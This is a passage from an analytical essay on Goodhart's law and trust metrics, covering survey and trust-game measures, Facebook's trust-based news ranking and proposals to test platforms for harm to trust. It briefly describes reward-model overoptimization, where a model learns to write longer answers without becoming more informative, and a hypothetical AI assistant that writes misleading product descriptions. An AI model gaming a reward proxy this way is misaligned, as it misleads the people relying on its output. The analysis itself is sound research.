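The discrepancy in these models is a single quantity, but it can have quite different causes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurred in the wallet calculation, where selecting for high scores also selected for favourable noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any imperfect measure. It is also the easiest type of Goodhart effect to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that chooses players by height alone, and recommends using Bayes' rule to adjust for the imperfect correlation. Multiplying the trust score by 0.58 is such an adjustment.

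In extremal Goodhart, the proxy moves outside the range where anyone has observed how it relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. No established national survey has found that 99% of people think most people can be trusted. A country that reached 99% might be exceptionally honest, or its people might have become afraid to give any other answer.

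Causal Goodhart requires intervention, not just selection. Suppose that honest conduct gives people good experiences of strangers, and that those experiences lead them to give trusting answers. A government can improve people's impressions of strangers by filling the news with stories about returned wallets, even if strangers are no more honest. It can also change the score directly by asking a softer question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an equivalent problem in AI training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long, but learning to write longer answers does not make a model more informative.

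Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. In a possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras for the reward. In a better documented case, the American bank Wells Fargo used sales of extra products to existing customers as a measure of its long-term relationships with them. Thomas and Uminsky describe how managers put intense pressure on staff to raise this figure, and staff responded by opening 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without customers' consent. This damaged the relationships the bank was trying to measure.

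### Conduct or reassurance

In a simple model, anyone with a trust target can raise the score in two ways. Suppose an AI developer earns a bonus when people report more trust in its system. It has ten units of effort to divide between conduct (making the system more reliable and honest) and reassurance (making people feel better about the system as it is). Each unit of conduct adds 0.2 to the score and 0.5 to trustworthiness, while each unit of reassurance adds 0.5 to the score and nothing to trustworthiness.

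| How the developer spends its ten units | Change in score | Change in trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| All on reassurance | +5 | 0 |
| Half on each | +3.5 | +2.5 |
| All on conduct | +2 | +5 |

A developer that wants the highest score puts all its resources into reassurance. Its score really does rise by 5, but its system is exactly as trustworthy as before.

This would not show up in past data. If developers had spent nothing on reassurance before the bonus existed, each 1-point rise in the score would have come with a rise of 2.5 in trustworthiness. An analyst who relied on that record would expect a 5-point rise in the score to bring an improvement of 12.5 in trustworthiness.

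The example is a simple case of a theory by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), they argue that when a job has several parts, performance pay also affects how people divide their attention among them. Critics of paying teachers by test scores, for example, warned that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even if the bonus is based on a good, objective measure of one part of the job. The harder the other parts are to measure, the weaker the incentive for the measured part should be.

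They also point out that an employer can restrict the competing activity instead of rewarding the desired one. If the developer may put no more than two units into reassurance, it maximizes its score by putting the other eight into conduct. The score then rises by only 2.6, but trustworthiness rises by 4.

The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that every unit of reassurance is equally effective. If people tire of reassurance, even a developer that cares only about its score will eventually shift some effort to conduct.

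### A trust game with excellent results

Behavioural measures have a similar weakness. If the receiver in a trust game starts with nothing and returns 20% of the tripled money, a sender who passes all of a $10 stake ends with $6 and the receiver with $24. The amount sent is the maximum allowed and the players' combined money has risen from $10 to $30, so the game would score well on both measures even though the sender lost $4.

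More generally, if the sender passes *x* dollars and the receiver returns 20%, the sender ends with 10 − 0.4*x* dollars and the two players together have 10 + 2*x*. Each extra dollar passed adds $2 to the total and costs the sender 40 cents. Anyone whose reward rises with the amount sent, or with the total, will want the sender to pass everything.

Neither measure changes if receivers become more honest. If the receiver returned 40% instead of 20%, the sender would end with $12 and the receiver with $18, but the amount sent would still be $10 and the total $30. To tell the two outcomes apart, a researcher has to look at what the sender gets back.

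Some economists would still prefer $30 to $10, even with an unfair split, because the receiver could compensate the sender and leave both better off than before. That is a reasonable argument for encouraging trust if someone makes the receiver pay, but otherwise the extra money does little to help the sender.

### The right amount of trust

Outside the laboratory, too, people can lose money by trusting too much. *The Right Amount of Trust* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2009) starts from a model of an investor who hands money to a partner. A share π of partners are honest and return part of the proceeds, while the rest keep everything. Investors who believe the honest share is τ keep investing until they expect the last dollar to bring back exactly one dollar. That dollar actually brings back π/τ dollars on average.

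Suppose 60% of partners are honest. An investor who believes 90% are honest gets back only 67 cents on the last dollar invested (0.6/0.9), and so has invested too much. One who believes 40% are honest gets back $1.50 on the last dollar (0.6/0.4), and could have earned more by investing more. Income is highest when the belief is correct, so on this account the right amount of trust is the amount that partners' actual honesty warrants.

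Butler and colleagues tested this with data on 102,298 people in the European Social Survey, which measures generalized trust from 0 to 10. After they adjusted for education, age, country and other characteristics, household income was highest among people who answered 7. It was 14% lower among those who answered 0 and 7.3% lower among those who answered 10. In countries where people trust less on average, income peaked at a lower level of trust, as the model implies if people in those countries are also less trustworthy.

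The fall in income at the highest trust level is less certain than the rise before it, because in the pooled data it comes mainly from people who chose 10, who could be unusual in other ways. Butler and colleagues found few systematic differences between these people and typical respondents. They also found a similar fall in Sweden, where high answers are common and income was about 7.7% lower at 10 than at its peak at 9. Higher income may also make people more trusting, which could explain the rise but not the fall.

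Butler and colleagues attribute the fall partly to fraud. In the raw data, people who trust more report being cheated less often, but this could be because being cheated makes people less trusting. The researchers therefore needed something that affects how much people trust but doesn't otherwise affect how often they are cheated. They used how much freedom people have at work, on the theory that managers give more freedom to trustworthy employees, and that trustworthy people expect others to be like themselves. By this method, greater trust led to more cheating by banks, food sellers, repairers and sellers of second-hand goods.

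That argument is ingenious but fragile. As Butler and colleagues acknowledge, people with more freedom at work may also be more skilled, and skill could affect both how often others cheat them and how often they notice. Another version of the paper (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2010) has evidence that does not depend on working conditions. It reports that first-generation immigrants from high-trust countries were cheated more often than those from low-trust countries, and that the difference had disappeared by the second generation. This fits the idea that immigrants bring their old expectations with them and that their children learn what the new country is like.

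The average person may still trust too little. Butler and colleagues estimate that in a country where the average answer is 5, income would be highest at 6.7. Very low trust also generally costs people more than very high trust. A campaign that raised trust might therefore make the average person richer even if nobody became more trustworthy. But it would harm people who already trust too much, and a score that rewards every increase equally gives the campaign's sponsor no reason to stop at 6.7.

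Butler and colleagues also distinguish between trust's effects on individuals and on society. Too little trust harms both, because people miss deals that would have created wealth. Too much trust can still create wealth, as it did in the trust game, but the gains may go to people who cheat. This may be why countries with higher trust scores tend to be richer across the whole scale, while individuals' incomes peak partway up it.

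### Four predictions

These models and findings suggest what happens when someone is under pressure to raise a trust score. Researchers can test these predictions only if they measure conduct separately from the score, for example by planting lost wallets or checking whether an AI system keeps its promises.

The first prediction is that trustworthiness will improve by less than the score suggests. This fails if the score rises because conduct improved, especially if the public is slow to notice. In the two-lever example, a developer that spent everything on conduct would gain 5 in trustworthiness and only 2 in the score. A fair test would therefore have to run long enough for people's opinions to catch up.

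Developers that earn a bonus for a higher trust score will probably shift spending toward whatever raises the score most per dollar, whether that is better conduct or public reassurance. Comparing their budgets with those of developers that earn no such bonus could test this prediction. The shift does no harm if better conduct is the cheaper option. That could happen if independent inspectors published reliable evidence about each system, because reassurance would then no longer work without good conduct behind it. The prediction could fail if a developer cared enough about its users to give up part of the bonus.

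If trust rises and trustworthiness does not, the people who do the extra trusting should bear the losses. To test this, researchers would need to record the trusters' gains and losses separately from everyone else's. In a trust game, the prediction fails if receivers return more than a third of what they receive, which is the break-even point for senders. It would also fail where people had been too suspicious, as Butler and colleagues think the average European is, or where the law made cheats repay their victims.

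Finally, a trust score should do less damage as a constraint than as a target. Suppose the developer with ten units of effort now wants to improve its system's conduct, but must also raise its score by at least 1 point. It can put all ten units into conduct, which raises trustworthiness by 5 and the score by 2. If the required rise is 3 points, it has to move about a third of its effort to reassurance, and trustworthiness rises by only 3.3. If the required rise is 5 points, all its effort has to go to reassurance, and the constraint does as much harm as the target did.

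A low threshold does not help if the developer is trying to maximize something other than good conduct. A developer interested only in profit would meet the 1-point requirement with two units of reassurance, because the same rise would take five units of conduct. Thresholds also give people a reason to manipulate cases that narrowly miss them. When English hospitals in the 2000s had targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some cancelled operations to free up staff, kept patients waiting in ambulances or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Hospitals saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours according to the official figures that Thomas and Uminsky cite, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time.

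## Facebook's ranking of news by surveyed trust

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would ask users how much they trusted particular news sites and use the answers to rank news stories. Publishers could gain or lose readers depending on their scores. The survey measured trust in publishers, not people's trust in one another or in AI, but it was still a case of an algorithm rewarding high trust scores. Researchers soon tested how good such scores were and whether people would distort their answers to influence the ranking.

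### The survey and its purpose

BuzzFeed News, in *This Is Facebook's News Survey*, published the whole questionnaire, which Facebook had written itself. It had only two questions:

- "Do you recognize the following websites?" (yes or no)
- "How much do you trust each of these domains?" (five possible answers, from "not at all" to "entirely")

Critics had accused Facebook of letting false stories spread before the 2016 American presidential election. *Facebook to let users rank 'trust' in news sources* (Chapman, 2018) reports that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had considered two alternatives to surveying users about which news sources they trusted. Facebook could have picked the reliable sources itself, but that was "not something we're comfortable with". It could also have asked outside experts, but Zuckerberg doubted that this would solve "the objectivity problem". He hoped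 the survey would separate outlets that people trusted across society from those that only their own audiences trusted.

Facebook told Engadget (*Facebook feigns accountability with ‘trusted’ news survey*, 2018) that an outlet's score would matter only if many different groups agreed about it, so high trust among the outlet's own readers was not supposed to be enough. Nobody could volunteer for the survey, which made it hard for an outlet's fans or enemies to flood it. In Twitter posts quoted by the marketing blog AdvertiseMint, Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed (the stream of posts on Facebook's main page), said the company sampled new people at random every day and adjusted the results to represent the population.

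Mosseri's announcement, *Helping Ensure News on Facebook Is From Trusted Sources* (2018), described the survey as one of many signals in the ranking. By May, Zuckerberg was telling news executives that it was already acting as "a boost or a suppression", Vice reported in *Facebook reveals the untrustworthy way it ranks news outlets for trust*. Nieman Lab's *Facebook has started boosting content from news outlets* (2018) reported that Facebook planned to "dial up the intensity of that over time". Facebook extended the policy to India, the UK, Germany, France, Italy and Spain in July and to Brazil in August.

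### Objections to the survey

Many journalists thought two questions were far too few. But Steven Smith, a political scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, told the journalism institute Poynter (2018) that asking a large random sample a few questions was "not so bad" as a method. The greater difficulty was that the answers would reflect the audience's biases. In The Washington Post's *Facebook Will Now Ask Users to Rank News Organizations They Trust* (2018), journalism professor Daniel Kreiss accused Facebook of "offloading" its responsibilities.

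Small publishers complained, more practically, that few users would recognize them. Scott Kleinberg, who worked for a publication for financial advisers, said in Digiday's *Cheatsheet* that few people outside the business had heard of it. A fake site, however, might benefit from a respectable name. Good Authority's *Facebook wants its users to drive out fake news* warned that users with a few seconds to answer might mistake the Denver Guardian, a fake news site, for a real newspaper.

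The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, had data on how partisan the answers might be. For *Which Brands do we Trust and Why?*, in the 2018 Digital News Report, it asked people to rate news outlets from 0 to 10. The table gives the American ratings for three outlets, which the researchers also reported in a Nieman Lab article. The last two columns convert the ratings into a score in two simple ways.

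| Outlet | Left-leaning respondents | Right-leaning respondents | Average of the two | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.08 | 2.40 | 4.74 | 2.40 |
| The New York Times | 7.55 | 3.04 | 5.30 | 3.04 |
| Fox News | 2.44 | 6.94 | 4.69 | 2.44 |

On average, CNN and Fox News are almost equally trusted, even though each one's audience is critical of the other. A bland site that everyone rated 4.7 would have the same average. If the algorithm used the lower of the groups' ratings, as a strict preference for broad trust would imply, the bland site would still score 4.7 and easily beat the others. Facebook did not disclose how it combined the groups' ratings, so nobody outside the company knows how close its method was to averaging them or using the lower one.

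Broad trust is a reasonable goal for a news outlet, but an outlet can also gain it by avoiding stories that would anger either side. The least polarising American outlets in the survey were local television news, The Wall Street Journal and Yahoo! News, which relied partly on news agencies. The researchers expected Facebook's policy to benefit traditional, non-partisan outlets most and to put newer digital outlets and tabloids at a disadvantage, even though these also frequently produced high-quality journalism.

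Attacks by an outlet's opponents can also lower its score, by making millions of people trust it less without any change in its reporting. The Reuters Institute linked the gap in trust for CNN to President Trump's repeated accusations that it was "fake news". In other cases, low trust may well be deserved. In Greece, Hungary and Spain, people trusted public broadcasters less because they thought the government interfered in editorial decisions or appointments.

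### Comparing users with fact-checkers

David Rand, a psychologist then at Yale, told Nieman Lab in *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018) that Facebook's plan had at first looked like "a pretty terrible idea", but that he then realised it could be tested. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Pennycook and Rand put Facebook's questions to about 1,000 Americans in each of two surveys. Respondents rated 60 sites, split equally among mainstream outlets, "hyperpartisan" sites with strongly slanted coverage (such as Breitbart on the right and Daily Kos on the left), and sites that published fake news.

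Survey respondents judged news sources much better than the critics had expected. When Democrats and Republicans had equal weight, every mainstream outlet except one scored higher than every hyperpartisan and fake news site. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but the gap between the parties was much smaller than the gap between mainstream outlets and the other sites. In the first survey, both parties trusted the public broadcaster PBS most.

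The crowd's ratings also had a correlation of 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers. Fact-checkers can be wrong or biased, but they are a reasonable benchmark. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) found that six sets of expert ratings of news sites generally agreed closely.

Nieman Lab reported that the correlation of 0.90 came largely from both groups giving very low ratings to hyperpartisan and fake sites. They disagreed much more about mainstream outlets, so the correlation does not mean that the crowd could rank one newspaper against another.

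A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that laypeople and fact-checkers both give the 20 mainstream sites an average of 3 out of 5 and the other 40 an average of 1.5. Within each group of sites, ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the laypeople's have nothing to do with the fact-checkers'. The difference between the two groups of sites adds 0.50 to the variance of each set of ratings, and differences within the groups add only 0.09. The overall correlation is therefore

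0.50 / (0.50 + 0.09) ≈ 0.85,

even though the laypeople have no idea which newspaper is better than another. The real crowd may have known more than that, but the example shows why the headline figure can't settle the matter. Facebook could use such ratings to push down fake news sites with some confidence. It had much less reason to use them to decide whether CNN should rank above CBS.

### What to do about unfamiliar sites

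The good results also depended on counting everyone's answers, including those of people who had never heard of a site. But Mosseri said Facebook threw out trust ratings from anyone who did not recognise the source, because it was "not even worth asking" them. Pennycook and Rand found that excluding these ratings greatly reduced the difference in trust between mainstream outlets and the others.

Discarding the opinions of people who don't know a news site does a lot of harm, even though those opinions are uninformed. People tend to distrust sites they have never heard of, and most people have never heard of most fake news sites. Those who do recognise a fake site are often the people who read and believe it, so if Facebook counts only their answers, the site's score comes largely from readers who already trust it.

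Suppose people rate their trust in a news outlet from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), and those who do not recognise the outlet give it an average of 1.2.

| Outlet | Share who recognise it | Average rating from those people | Average rating from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known newspaper | 90% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Fake news site | 5% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Excellent specialist newspaper | 5% | 4.0 | 1.3 |

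Facebook's method scores the fake site almost level with the well-known newspaper. Counting everyone separates them clearly, but then the specialist newspaper scores as low as the fake site. Kleinberg's complaint was therefore justified, and Rand acknowledged that counting everyone keeps out good sites along with bad ones, while Facebook's filter lets in both. Rand suggested showing people a random selection of a site's headlines before they rate it. That would be slower and more expensive, but people would judge some of the site's work and not just its name.

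### Would people game the ratings?

Respondents had no reason to lie, because their answers would not affect anyone's News Feed. If they had known that Facebook would use the ratings, Goodhart's law might have applied, with Republicans exaggerating their trust in Breitbart and Democrats exaggerating their distrust of Fox News.

Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, tested this with 984 Americans. Each person rated 30 of 89 sites, ten of each kind. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the overall results would be shared with Facebook so that more users would see content from highly trusted sites. The other half took the survey without being told this.

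Telling people about the ranking made almost no difference to how well they separated good sites from bad ones. Across the whole sample, mainstream outlets scored 0.74 points higher than the others on the five-point scale. The gap was 0.02 points narrower among those who knew about the ranking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.13 points narrower to 0.08 points wider, so a loss of even a fifth of the gap is unlikely. On the 60 sites that fact-checkers had also rated, the correlation between the crowd's ratings and theirs was 0.868 without the information and 0.877 with it.

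Some people seem to have answered strategically. Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of the same site differed slightly more among those who knew about the ranking. Epstein and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the evidence was only moderately strong (*p* = 0.035), so the result needs repeating. The two parties exaggerated by about the same amount in opposite directions, so the effects cancelled out in the average.

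These exaggerations would not cancel out under every scoring rule. Suppose Democrats give an outlet 2.0 and Republicans give it 3.0. If each side exaggerates by 0.2, the ratings become 1.8 and 3.2. The average is still 2.5, but the lower rating has dropped. A platform that requires agreement between groups would therefore penalise the outlet, and Facebook said it wanted such agreement. The effect in the experiment was small, so this probably would not have changed much, but the finding that exaggerations cancel out applies to averages and not necessarily to Facebook's method.

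Epstein and colleagues also warn that people might take their influence more seriously if Facebook itself were asking. It is hard to know how much this matters. A single respondent in a random sample has very little effect on the ranking, so lying achieves almost nothing. The researchers also cite evidence that most people dislike lying and do not care much about politics.

Publishers have far more to gain. A higher trust score could bring them more readers and therefore more money, so they might spend on reassuring readers instead of on better reporting. They can't easily reach the people in a random sample, but they can advertise their honesty to everyone, choose a reputable-sounding name or drop stories that divide their audience. The experiment is good evidence against one way of gaming a trust score, but it did not test any of these tactics, which the incentives make the most likely.

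### What became of the signal

Facebook gradually supplemented surveyed trust in publishers with measures of the journalism itself. In June 2020, it began to favour original reporting and articles that clearly identified their authors (Facebook, 2020). After the presidential election that November, it gave more weight to an internal score for the quality of an outlet's journalism. According to Engadget, this made CNN and the public radio network NPR more visible and partisan sites less so, until Facebook reversed the change the following month.

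Facebook still used surveyed trust in its ranking in September 2021, when it published guidelines on which content it demoted. Tobitt (2021) reported in *Facebook shares publisher dos and don’ts to avoid content demotion* that Facebook was demoting publishers that were "broadly untrusted" in its surveys and boosting trusted ones, but would not say by how much.

Leaked documents from the same period show that staff disagreed about what a low score should mean. Some employees objected that Breitbart remained in News Tab, a separate section for reliable news, despite its very low scores for trust and quality, according to Engadget's *Facebook documents show inner turmoil over approach to conservative content*. A senior researcher replied that a rule against publishers with falling scores might catch Breitbart, but that trust in CNN had also fallen two years earlier, and asked, "would we take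 the same approach for them too?" The exchange comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Wall Street Journal Provides New Evidence of Facebook Politically-Driven Intervention in Content* (2021). Facebook could not tell from the survey whether an outlet's score had fallen because its reporting had got worse or because a president had been attacking it.

In March 2023, Facebook's parent company, Meta, removed "Posts from Broadly Untrusted News Publishers" from its list of demoted content. Meta explained only that it no longer used this as a ranking signal, in the change log of its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. It had already stopped demoting articles without a named author in 2022. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that in January 2025 Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. In July 2025, Meta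 also removed its guideline on unoriginal news articles.

Facebook never published the trust scores, the formula that combined them or the size of the boost and the penalty. It also published no evidence on whether the signal made the news people saw more accurate, or whether publishers changed their behaviour to improve their scores. It could have measured the effect on accuracy by, for example, switching the signal off for a random group of users and having fact-checkers compare the stories each group saw.

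### A usable measure and a doubtful use

Meta ended the policy in the same few years that it dropped several other measures of news quality, including some that had nothing to do with trust, so it may have lost interest in judging publishers. The end of the policy therefore doesn't prove that surveyed trust does not work, and there is no public evidence that Meta ended it because of gaming.

The survey measure was better than its critics thought, at least for finding the worst sites. The stronger criticism is of how Facebook used it. The company discarded the answers of people who did not know a site, which made the ratings much less informative. If it kept doing so, the favourable studies tested a better system than the one Facebook ran. Facebook also boosted the most trusted publishers, although the ratings were a much weaker guide to quality among mainstream outlets. It is unknown whether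 using the survey made the News Feed better or worse.

The evidence fits a more modest use of surveyed trust, in which a platform demotes sites that almost everyone distrusts but does not reward trust above that level. Trust would then act much like a constraint, and CNN and Fox News would have little reason to compete for a higher score. Small publishers would still need protection, because a minimum score could exclude them just for being unknown.

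Surveys could also ask about individual articles instead of the publisher. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 Americans judged the accuracy of 207 articles from their headlines and opening sentences. Small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed well with three fact-checkers who had researched each article. On such a test, a newspaper's score could reflect the accuracy of its stories, whether the newspaper was unknown or widely trusted.

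## A proposal to test platforms with the generalized-trust question

Facebook's survey asked users what they thought of news sites. *Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) proposed that platforms also ask users what they think of one another. A platform would ask the generalized-trust question of randomly chosen users with and without a new feature, and would have to act if the feature made people less trusting. Nobody would earn anything by raising the score, so the proposal avoids the main fault of a trust target. But a useful test needs tens of thousands of respondents and can miss harm to people outside the trial, and a fall in trust is not always harmful.

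### What the test would involve

Content moderators deal with individual posts, such as threats or pirated videos. Lubin and Gilbert focus on "structural harms", which come from a product as a whole and appear only across a population. They draw on the example of the 19th-century public health movement. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a contaminated water pump without knowing what in the water caused the disease. A platform could likewise learn that a feature harms people before anyone understands how.

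Platforms already run experiments in which they give a feature to some users, withhold it from others and compare how much time each group spends on the product. Lubin and Gilbert would add questions about mental health and trust to these experiments and apply a "do no harm" standard alongside the company's growth targets. For trust, they suggest the generalized-trust question, possibly with questions on whether people are fair and helpful.

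A company would test each major feature during its initial release to a small share of users. It would test smaller changes in batches, at least once a quarter, by comparing users who had received a batch with a holdout group that had not. It could also hold out a random group from its entire user base, and return to the last tested version if the current one did harm. The duties would grow with the number of monthly users. A product with 1 million would need only a plan, while one with 100 million would need monthly assessments. The rules would also cover generative AI built into large search engines.

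Trust would therefore be a constraint rather than a target. Lubin and Gilbert expect most products to pass easily, so the pressure would fall on those that fail. In February 2021, the non-profit Fellow Americans tested 25 Super Bowl commercials and found that those with a positive tone, or with ordinary Americans telling their own stories, tended to raise trust. Lubin and Gilbert caution that the data were too limited for broad conclusions. Still, a platform with a feature that lowered trust might pass by adding cheerful videos to the feed instead of fixing the feature.

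### Who chooses the measure

Companies would run the tests, but the metrics would have to come from "legitimate sources that clearly reflect the will of affected publics". Lubin and Gilbert would prefer a body of experts to choose them, which is a somewhat different standard, since experts can pick a reliable question without the public having agreed on what it wants. Outside evaluators with no financial stake, probably from universities or non-profits, would analyse the results and publish a summary. The raw data would stay on the company's systems, but outsiders would learn much more from the summary than they ever did about Facebook's ranking of news.

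Lubin and Gilbert want to start with mental health and trust because they consider both apolitical, which is doubtful for trust. In *Americans’ Trust in One Another*, Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025) report that 21% of Black and 23% of Hispanic Americans say most people can be trusted, compared with 40% of White and 38% of Asian Americans. The differences remain after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. They also note that distrust can be a rational response to hardship. A feed that showed more accurate reports of racial discrimination might lower trust, and whether to call that harm is a political question.

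Lubin and Gilbert's evidence includes a similar case. In late 2020 and early 2021, Fellow Americans tested messages that urged people to follow Covid-19 guidelines. In the most persuasive ones, nurses described emergency rooms and how people who ignored the safety rules had made things worse. These messages also tended to lower trust in other people. Later messages that celebrated people's successes still persuaded viewers but didn't reduce trust in the same way.

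Lubin and Gilbert think the loss of trust was probably worth it, but an automatic "do no harm" rule could have blocked the nurses' videos for warning viewers about a real danger. The test detects whether trust has fallen. Showing whether the new level is warranted requires a separate measure of conduct.

### How many people a test needs

The number depends partly on how many people give the trusting answer, and recent American figures vary widely. Silver and colleagues found 34% in 2023–24, the same as in the General Social Survey of 2018 and down from 46% in 1972. *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an online data essay from Well-Being in America, reports that the General Social Survey's own figure had fallen to 24.8% by 2024. The Badger Institute, a Wisconsin think tank, reports 51% in a Marquette University Law School poll from November 2025. Marquette appears to have offered the harsher alternative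 that most people cannot be trusted, which may explain its higher figure. The gap between the other two surveys is harder to explain, because both offered caution as the alternative.

Let *p*₀ be the share of trusting answers without the feature and *p*₁ the share with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

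respondents in each group. If the feature lowers trust from 34% to 33%, that comes to

7.85 × (0.2244 + 0.2211) / 0.0001 ≈ 35,000.

Each group would have to be nearly as large as the national sample behind the 34% figure, which Pew Research Center's *Methodology* puts at 36,908. With a baseline of 24.8%, the test would need about 29,000 people per group, and with a baseline of 51%, about 39,000. The required group size depends much more on the size of the effect than on the baseline.

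| True fall in trust, starting from 34% | Respondents needed per group | Chance of detecting it with 10,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,350 | Over 99% |
| 2 points | 8,700 | 85% |
| 1 point | 35,000 | 32% |
| Half a point | 140,000 | 11% |

Large platforms could find 70,000 respondents. Lubin and Gilbert cite a report that tens of thousands of people opt in to Facebook's surveys every week. But one point is a large effect for a single feature. Trust in the United States fell by 12 points between 1972 and 2018, or about a quarter of a point a year, so a feature that lowered trust by one point would equal about four years of that decline. A harmful feature could easily have an effect too small for the test to detect.

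Much therefore depends on whether evaluators must show harm or the company must show that any harm is small. Lubin and Gilbert would restrict a product only when evaluators find "demonstrable societal harms", a rule that favors companies with small surveys. With 1,000 people per group, a feature that lowers trust by one point has only a 7% chance of producing a significant result, so it nearly always passes. The alternative is to make the company show that any fall is smaller than one point. A harmless feature would also need about 35,000 people per group to pass that test 80% of the time, but a company that surveyed too few people would usually fail.

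Small losses can also add up. If trust falls by half a point each quarter and every test compares the product only with its previous version, most tests will miss the decline, even though it totals two points after a year. A holdout group that stayed on the original version all year would reveal the full two-point drop, and 8,700 people per group would usually be enough to detect it.

Evaluators could reduce the required sample by asking the same people before and after, but individuals' answers are unstable. Carlin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between answers seven months apart, and at that correlation the required sample would shrink by only about a fifth.

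Averages can also hide harm. If a feature lowers trust by 8 points among a tenth of users and raises it by 1 point among the rest, the overall average rises slightly. Lubin and Gilbert therefore want separate results for groups at risk, and extra respondents from those groups. This is expensive because each group needs its own large sample. Detecting a one-point fall from 21% among Black Americans would take about 26,000 respondents with the feature and as many without it. Testing more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If evaluators test a harmless feature in ten separate groups, with a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding harm in each, they have about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm.

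### Harm outside the trial

A larger sample does not help if the feature affects people who don't have it. Suppose an online marketplace tests an AI assistant that writes flattering product descriptions. Sellers who use it find it easier to sell, which raises their trust by half a point. But the descriptions mislead buyers, and if every seller used the assistant, everyone's trust would fall by three points.

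The marketplace gives the assistant to a random 10% of users. Misleading descriptions are then a tenth as common as they would be after a full launch, so they lower everyone's trust by 0.3 points. Trust ends up 0.2 points higher than before among users with the assistant and 0.3 points lower among users without it. The trial shows a benefit of 0.5 points, so the assistant passes. Once everyone has it, trust is 2.5 points lower than before.

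The trial can also make a feature look less useful than it is. If a feature makes its users more honest or polite, much of the benefit goes to the people they deal with, many of whom are in the comparison group.

Lubin and Gilbert's main argument is that the worst harms come from how users affect one another, but a trial that randomizes individual users is bad at detecting those harms. Holding people out of the whole product does not solve the problem either, since they still live among its users.

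A better design would give the feature to whole towns and compare them with towns that do not have it. Most of the people whom users deal with locally would then be in the same group. The drawback is that people in one town tend to resemble one another, so each extra respondent there adds less information. Silver and colleagues found that 46% of people in the San Francisco area said most people can be trusted, compared with 24% in the Riverside area, also in California. If only 1% of the variation in answers lay between towns, and evaluators surveyed 1,000 people in each, the required sample would grow by a factor of

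1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11.

Detecting a one-point change would then take about 385,000 people in 385 towns for each group. Evaluators could reduce these numbers by measuring trust in each town beforehand. But on a platform where people mostly deal with strangers far away, clusters of users who often interact would be a better unit than towns.

### A trial of five different feeds

Researchers have run something close to the proposed test without the platforms' help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide for researchers, explains how a browser extension can intercept a user's feed and reorder it before it appears. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used this method on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 American presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their ordinary feeds or use one of five alternatives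 for up to six months.

Participants answered the General Social Survey's trust question on a slider from 0 to 100. Across the five alternative feeds, trust rose by 1.7 points, or 0.062 standard deviations. The table also shows changes in polarization, measured as how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| What the feed did | Change in trust (standard deviations) | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
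|---|---|---|
| Promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage | +0.097* | −0.042* |
| Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | +0.078 | −0.011 |
| Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | +0.068 | −0.044* |
| Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | +0.041 | −0.020 |
| Promoted constructive posts only | +0.025 | −0.015 |

The overall result for trust is encouraging but not strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.3 points, and trust was a secondary outcome among several tested. A trial of this precision can reliably detect only effects of about 2.2 points or more. The published questionnaire also puts "Most people can be trusted" at 0 and "You can't be too careful" at 100, so higher scores mean less trust. Stray and colleagues describe the result as a rise in trust, so they presumably reversed the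 scale before the analysis, but if they did not, trust fell.

The increase in trust also differed between groups. It was 0.107 standard deviations among participants who were not White but only about 0.04 among White participants, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

Stray and colleagues found that trust increased, but they found no effect on well-being or on empathy with the other party, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The trial also does not show whether anyone became more trustworthy. A companion study is due to report how toxic participants' own posts were, which would at least measure conduct.

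Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They expect the benefits would be larger in that case, because less polarized users share less polarizing posts and because politicians and journalists might adapt to the new ranking. That is plausible, but people who write posts for a living would also have a reason to learn which posts are wrongly ranked as constructive discussion.

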